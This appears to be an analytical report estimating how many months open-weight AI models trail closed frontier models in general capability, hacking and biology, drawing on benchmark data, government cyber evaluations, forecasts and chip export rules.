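An analyst can calculate a lag only after it has ended, so a simple average leaves out lags that are still running, which are likely to include the longest. For example, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had still not caught up with o1 on WeirdML after 11 months.

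Averaging only the completed lags underestimates the true lag. Suppose open models matched three capability levels after 3, 4 and 5 months and have not matched a fourth after 11. The completed lags average 4 months. Counting the fourth as 11 months raises the average to 5.75, and the true average must be higher because the fourth lag has not ended. Recent levels make the bias worse because a two-month-old closed model can enter the average of completed lags only if an open model matched it in less than two months.

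Statisticians call the unfinished cases "censored". Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their methods would also work here. Epoch's day-by-day average partly avoids the bias, because the gap keeps growing until a better open model appears.

### Which release dates count

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and scaling01 measured its lag from that day. But the weights were not due until the end of the month, and until then Moonshot hosted K3 and could monitor or withdraw it. Counting from the announcement therefore makes the lag about two weeks too short. AISI was waiting for the weights before running its own tests.

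Developers of closed models often have a capability long before they release it publicly. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

This is a serious problem for access restrictions, because the public cannot freely use a restricted model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, 63 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, against 160 for Fable 5. The lag starts when the first closed model reaches a level of capability, however few people may use it. So if the two models are equal in general capability, the lag to Kimi K3.1 Pro was 211 days, or almost seven months, rather than the 148 days measured from Fable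 5.

Delays on the open side need no such correction, since nobody can download a model before its developer publishes it.

### Tests that developers can practise for

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own technical paper, which puts the model three to six months behind the frontier. Other estimates for the model range from about two to eight months.

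| Source of estimate | Evidence | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's data | Tests that DeepSeek chose to report | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own technical paper | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | Its own set of tests, some of them private | About 8 months |

CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this combined measure, the open-weight model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, had roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

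One likely reason for the difference is that developers train their models on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, which raises their scores more than their general ability. Epoch AI writes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers do more of this training. The problem also affects Epoch's own index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists many public tests, and for some older ones the scores come from the model developers themselves.

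Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, because CAISI's tests cover different skills from DeepSeek's. Private tests can also be unfair to open models. METR has to find an outside company that will run an open model without keeping the confidential test questions, and a faulty set-up would lower the model's score. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on cloud hardware and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

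The gap also depends on how much help the instructions give. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on analysing brain scans, with and without a written protocol. The best closed model led the best open one by 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1 when both had the protocol, and by 0.291 when neither did. The researchers tested only open models they could run on their own machines, so larger ones might have done better. Still, a benchmark with detailed instructions may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in work where the method isn't given.

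### When the tests change

Test-makers replace tests that have become too easy, so the meaning of a score can change within months. Artificial Analysis built version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index from nine tests. By November, version 5.0.1 was in use and included only four of the nine, all revised, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model could therefore match a restricted model on the old version but fall short of it on the new one.

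Scoring old models on new tests creates a different problem. Weak models all score close to zero, so their order becomes mostly noise. yaroslavvb had to remove one model, Solar Mini, by hand because the current index ranked it above open models that had clearly been better in early 2024. Cloutier and colleagues avoid this by using separate tests for each period, but they cannot follow one continuous trend as a result.

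METR's time horizons changed in the same way. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*). Under the formula L = d × log₂ r, the shorter doubling time alone cuts the calculated lag by about a fifth.

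An order that ends when an open-weight model matches a restricted one should name the tests and their versions at the start. It should probably also list the skills separately. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits capability into four kinds because some benchmark results don't fit on a single scale.

### Why careful estimates range from weeks to a year

The estimates for Kimi K3 depend heavily on the choice of index. scaling01 puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Fitting smooth trend lines to each country's best models gives 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively. One reason for the difference between the indexes is that tests of AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and K3 was unusually strong in both areas.

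Estimates vary most for coding. The long estimates, of eight months to a year, come from people who give models unfamiliar problems, count only clear matches, or include levels that open models haven't reached. WeirdML, for example, found 11 months without a match, though that finding dates from 2025. CAISI's eight months is an average across five fields, but its private coding test was one of those on which DeepSeek's model did worst. By the summer of 2026, the lag had almost disappeared on some well-known coding tests. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier. K3 also led a ranking for building websites, but it trailed Fable 5 by 81.2 to 86.6 on FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering problems.

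A lag of five to eight months seems better supported than the popular figure of three or four for a restricted model's general capability. Epoch's strict rule gives six months, the recent forward measurements by Cloutier and colleagues give about five to six, and CAISI gives eight. The 211 days from Mythos Preview to Kimi K3.1 Pro also fit this range, if scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview is right. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after only 64 days, so a five-month restriction on Fable 5.1 would have outlasted that model's general advantage by almost three months.

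## Is the lag different for dangerous capabilities?

In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, which is close to the lag in general capability. But the figure depends on which hacking skill the tests cover. An open-weight model can also be near the frontier in general capability but far behind at hacking. In their safety policies, developers usually treat biology as the other main danger, but the few published biology tests do not give a lag in months.

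### Short tasks and simulated attacks

AISI published its first estimate of the hacking lag in July 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it came out. Both models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

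One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering. AISI sorts them by the experience typically needed to solve them: 18 need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need an expert with more than ten. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, used the same results to place DeepSeek's model lower, somewhere between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. If that is right, the latest model it had fully matched was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

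The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish on its own. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test, but GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model.

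The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so real costs may differ. AISI gave every model the same limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, rather than the same budget. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, so a comparison at equal cost would probably show a shorter lag.

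AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The most serious limitation for setting an expiry date is that the comparisons include only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April with some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

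### Why long attacks give a longer lag

The steps of an attack come one after another, so small differences in reliability compound. If a model completes each step independently with probability p, its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. Over 32 steps, a model with p = 0.99 finishes 72% of the time and one with p = 0.95 finishes 19%. On separate tasks as difficult as these steps, the two would score almost the same, 99% and 95%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, but compounding should still widen the gap on long attacks.

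A missing skill also holds a model back more on a range. A model that lacks one skill may fail a few of 70 separate tasks, but on a range it may never get past the step that requires that skill. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The difference between four and seven months is imprecise because AISI dates an open-weight model by the closed model nearest to it in performance, and developers release new closed models only every few months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on the range, so a shift of one closed model accounts for the whole difference. AISI also considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

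The token limit can matter even more than the type of test. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, and puts GLM-5, an open-weight model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours. Rerunning its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens raised the horizon to 10.5 hours. Recent models have doubled their horizon every 5.7 months, so by the formula L = d × log₂ r the larger limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag. A replication test for a restricted model would therefore have to fix the token limit as well as the tasks.

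### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, a heavily audited code library that developers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

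The lag for finding flaws may therefore be very short, although recognising a flaw that someone has already found is presumably easier than finding it in a large program. Nobody can currently measure this lag well. Epoch AI knew of no public test for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

Exploits are easier to test. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on this index in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that its score matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview in April.

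Epoch AI counted those six to seven months up to October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks later. If it did, the lag behind GPT-5.4 was then between five and six months. On 23 October, 199 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 had still not matched it. But GLM-5.3 was already dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it built working exploits for Firefox from patches that had not yet reached users.

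Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The index also includes results from AISI's own tasks and ranges, so its agreement with AISI is weaker confirmation than if the two were independent.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the leaders in general capability but far behind them at hacking. British and American government testers examined it together in July, before Moonshot had published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never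 reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they choose. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one success that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

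The testers did not convert these scores into a lag, but an earlier test implies that the lag at Kimi K3's score was at least 111 days. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, so a closed model had passed Kimi K3's score by 7 April, 111 days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Another closed model may have passed it earlier, which would make the lag longer. The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24% in the other. The joint assessment was also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting setup limited the testers to a few tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

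The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weak result, since the American science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks many answers about hacking, so a model trained on its answers would presumably learn less about hacking than about other subjects. If that is right, restricting a hosted model's hacking skills also lengthens the lag, and an estimate based on unrestricted models would be too short. But this is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot's next model caught up quickly.

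### From Claude Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more computing power spent on post-training, the stage that follows initial training. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. No open-weight model had reached this level before. Neither model completed the hardest range.

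The lag between the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November was 148 days, or about five months.

The lag for Mythos Preview, the original restricted model, was probably longer. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably matched Mythos Preview too, after 211 days. That is just under seven months, the top of the range AISI had measured for older models. The lag was no longer than that even though Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in closed models (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), which might have given Anthropic's partners a much longer head start than usual. AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held".

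AISI published this result on 8 December, 34 days after the weights came out. A restriction set to expire when AISI announced the result would have stayed in place for those 34 days, even though the capability was no longer scarce.

### Hacking compared with general capability

The hacking estimates for 2026 mostly agree, once it is clear what each one counts.

| Source | Open-weight model | Hacking test | Lag |
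|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of task | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months, counted to October |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | About 5 months from Mythos 5 |

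It's harder to say whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in overall capability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged less in hacking than in overall capability, but Kimi K3 lagged more.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also seems to be weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest. According to Raschka, it was only 64 days behind in general capability when its weights came out, but AISI found it comparable in hacking to Mythos 5, which was 148 days old. AISI's comparison does not rule out that Kimi K3.1 Pro had also matched a newer closed model in hacking.

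Timing may explain most of the difference between Epoch AI's lag figures for hacking and general capability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for general capability from January to May, and a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October. By then, the general gap had also grown to about six months by Raschka's measurements.

An official can't estimate the lag for hacking by adding or subtracting a month from a general lag, because the hacking lag is longer than the general one for some open-weight models and shorter for others. For a restriction on hacking, four to seven months is a better starting point than a lag taken from any general index. The upper half of that range fits restrictions on long, unaided attacks, where the Mythos models also stood out.

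### Removing hacking skills before release

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to make the model worse at hacking, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81.0%, still far more than Kimi K3's 33.3%.

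This set the model back by only a few weeks. The score would otherwise have risen by 57.2 points in the 99 days between the launches of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The missing 9.5 points equal 16 days of progress if the score rose steadily, or 27 days if the odds of solving a task did. These conversions are rough, since Moonshot's progress probably came in bursts.

How much the cuts affect the measured lag depends on the restricted model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 even after the cuts, so the lag from Mythos 5 would have been 148 days either way. But if a restricted model had scored 88% on Moonshot's test, the full version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have matched it on 4 November and the released version would not, so the lag would have continued until someone published a better open-weight model. A cut worth a few weeks of progress can therefore add months to the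 lag or leave it unchanged.

One company's restraint also matters less when its rivals do not follow it. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot's cuts kept only the capability between 85.7% and 90.5% from being openly available. People who download a model can also restore skills that the developer removed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) warns that they can train dangerous capabilities into it without the developer seeing. The released version's score is therefore a guide to what ordinary downloaders can do immediately, but a skilled group may get closer to the full version's score.

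Z.ai's limit on GLM-5.3 was simpler. It planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. A delay like this adds at most its own length to the lag, and less if another open-weight model reaches the same capability first. Both decisions were voluntary, so an official who uses them to set an expiry date is relying on a foreign company not to change its mind.

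### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. The most specific result comes from OpenAI, which tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risks. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks.

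The test may have been too easy to separate the best models, which scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the 1.2-point difference doesn't establish that there was almost no lag. The comparison also doesn't measure how long an outside developer needs to catch up, because OpenAI built both gpt-oss-120b and the closed model. The result is also more than a year old.

In 2026, the safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article does not give a separate figure for biology. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could be used for either research or harm.

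CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it measures willingness to help rather than ability. CAISI's general science tests do check answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. Models that can answer difficult textbook science questions are evidently no longer scarce, but a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone produce a weapon.

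Even the starting date of a biology lag is uncertain. To measure how long open-weight models take to catch up, an analyst needs to know when a closed model first reached the dangerous level, and developers have trouble telling. Zhang quotes Anthropic admitting in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

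Officials can't safely apply the hacking figures to biology, and AISI says explicitly that its results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. An official setting an expiry date for a biology restriction would have to choose it without a measured lag.

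## How well can the lag be forecast?

Forecasters have predicted the open-weight lag to within a few months. In May and June 2026, three people gave ranges for how far open models trailed at hacking or when they would catch up, and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell within all three ranges. A trend line that projected open models would catch up on 3 December 2026 was off by about three months. This record is short because few people publish forecasts precise enough to score.

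### Six forecasts and their results

Epoch AI published an early estimate in late 2024. TIME quoted the lead researcher, Ben Cottier, as saying that the best open model was about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly.

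In about June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, made two forecasts from Artificial Analysis' test data in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). He first plotted the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on about 3 December. Dborin did not believe this date. He repeated the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average gap had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching up was in coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while the gap on most other tests had grown moderately.

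The other three forecasts were expert judgements about hacking or the Mythos models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was still six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On 4 June Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that AISI expected them to catch up with Mythos within months. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, estimated in June that open Mythos-class models were four to eight months away.

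| Date | Claim | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Epoch AI: about a year behind, closing rapidly | Benchmark scores and training compute | Epoch AI found 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026, using a different measure |
| May 2026 | Amodei: China 6 to 12 months behind at dangerous hacking | Judgement | Probable match to Mythos Preview after 6.9 months |
| 4 June 2026 | Strait: 5 to 7 months behind at hacking | Judgement of an official whose institute tests models | Same |
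| June 2026 | Mollick: open Mythos-class models in 4 to 8 months | Judgement | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 4 to 5 months later |
| About June 2026 | Dborin: no gap on 3 December | Straight line through one index | Raschka measured 93 days on 3 December |
| About June 2026 | Dborin: just under 5 months, with no trend | Average of 18 benchmarks | The same 93 days, about 2 months below the average |

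The three judgements should count as one success, because all three depended on a single model. They were also easy to get right. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and anyone who repeated that figure in April would have been right about Mythos Preview too.

Amodei's estimate was about dangerous hacking skills, and such a forecast can look wrong if someone scores it with a general index. Axios contrasted the estimate with Kimi K3, which came out ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks but was far behind in those skills.

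Epoch's 2024 estimate is hard to judge because Epoch later changed its measure. The later three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, and 22 of those 34 months came before the 2024 report. Open models catching up therefore can't explain the whole drop from a year to three months. The measured lag depends heavily on the method. Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to match the original GPT-4, but it was only 71 days behind the first closed model to reach the same score, according to Raschka.

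TIME wrote in 2024 that the gap could shrink further if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but Llama 4 was not the best open model. In the data behind Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, its larger version scored 133.5, while an update of DeepSeek V3 released 12 days earlier scored 136.2. A forecast of the lag based on Meta's plans would have missed the stronger open model from DeepSeek.

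### Why trend lines fail

Dborin's trend line and Raschka's measurement use different Artificial Analysis indexes, so the 93-day error is approximate. The flat average had a smaller error, about two months, but its accuracy depended on the day of measurement. By Raschka's method, a 150-day forecast would have been about 40 days too short on 3 November and 86 days too long on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

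A trend line also depends on which tests the analyst chooses. yaroslavvb found the widest gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 came out. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and finds the smallest gap at about the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. A trend line starting that winter would show the gap shrinking in the first data set and growing in the second. The second analysis also puts open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

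Cloutier and colleagues instead divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long in each new era to catch up with its first closed model. The lag in the latest era was 4.8 months, so another halving would give about 2.4 months. Three eras are very few points for a trend, and the pattern did not hold for the Mythos models at hacking, where Kimi K3.1 Pro took 4.9 months to match Mythos 5. The pattern may have continued on general tests. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights about seven weeks after Fable 5 came out.

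A more basic problem with trend lines is that the lag results from many companies' decisions. A change in any of the following causes can reverse its direction.

### Computing power and copying

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert calls it surprising that closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

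One reason may be that followers need much less computing to reach a level somebody else has already reached. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI, slightly more than the 147.4 of Grok 4, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, and that training GPT-5, which scored 150.0, took about 11 times as much. Epoch labels its compute estimates for both closed models speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference.

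Followers also save effort by copying. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, and the others work out what it did and repeat it. Distillation speeds this up. American developers have been trying to block it, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports some success. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

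Lambert had bet that changes in distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. He thinks Chinese laboratories have enough skilled people and computing power to keep up on established benchmarks without distillation. The delay to GLM-5.5 is fairly weak evidence against this. On 23 November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size. If that is true, Z.ai can still make progress while its largest model is late.

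### The chip rule of November 2026

The US government can also lengthen the lag by making it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power. American export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote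 computing to get around existing restrictions.

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. This would lengthen the lag even if each new model caught up as far as before, because the gap would have longer to grow between releases. If Moonshot always had the leading open model, doubling the interval to 12 months would add three months to the average gap. Other developers would probably release something better in the meantime, which would reduce the effect. But a developer with less computing power might not catch up as far with each release, which would increase it.

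The rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Headlines in late November were pessimistic about the Chinese companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and American developers simultaneously restricting methods those companies had long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a lag of up to nine months. Nobody can score that forecast yet. The 93-day gap on 3 December is not evidence for or against it, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights before the rule took effect.

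### Faster progress in closed laboratories

Cloutier and colleagues calculate an average of 51 days between OpenAI and Anthropic model releases in the current era, compared with 120 and 213 days between frontier releases in the two previous eras. Faster progress at the frontier can shorten or lengthen the lag, depending on whether open developers also speed up.

Suppose closed and open models both gain 2 points a month on an index, and open models are 8 points behind. The lag is then 8/2 = 4 months. If both groups double their speed, the lag drops to two months, even though open models are still 8 points behind. If only the closed models speed up, to 4 points a month, they gain 24 points in six months. Open models have to gain 24 + 8 = 32 points to reach the same level, which takes them 16 months at their old speed, so the lag at that level is 16 − 6 = 10 months.

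Lambert expects American closed laboratories to draw clearly ahead, partly because, he says, developers increasingly train models on the kind of work customers do with them, and companies with popular products see far more of that work. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can dominate. The argument is plausible, but Lambert also admits that open models had stayed closer than he and many other experts expected. In another Interconnects article, he describes a gap of about six months as "holding steady".

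### Decisions to stop publishing weights

An open-weight lag exists only because some developers give away models that cost a lot to train, and they can change their minds quickly. On 13 August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of one of its top-tier Max models for the first time. Yicai's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* presented this as part of a growing trend among Chinese developers. But 95 days later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba said the new model did better on coding tests than Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). China's best coding model may therefore have been one without open weights.

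Before Alibaba's August release, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* had described a move away from open weights. A forecast of a longer lag based on that article would have looked wrong in August and right in November. The article also gives a reason why open releases would probably continue. Distillation makes it fairly cheap to train a model slightly below the Chinese frontier, and a company with such a model gets more attention by giving it away than by trying to sell it. This argument will be weaker if American developers succeed in blocking distillation.

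A funding shortage could have the same effect as a change of policy. Lambert expects Chinese developers of open models to have trouble raising money, possibly starting in late 2026, and thinks this would show in their models' capabilities three to nine months later.

Other countries' open models limit how much Chinese companies can affect the lag. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing open models, people could still download American ones such as Amazon's Ergo. The lag in general capability would then be closer to six months than three, at least at first.

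### What wider studies of AI forecasting found

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the median forecast was 12.7% and the best actual score was 50.3%. For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

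The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in a tournament it ran in 2022. The questions included three benchmark scores and the date when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of only 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from AI experts. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

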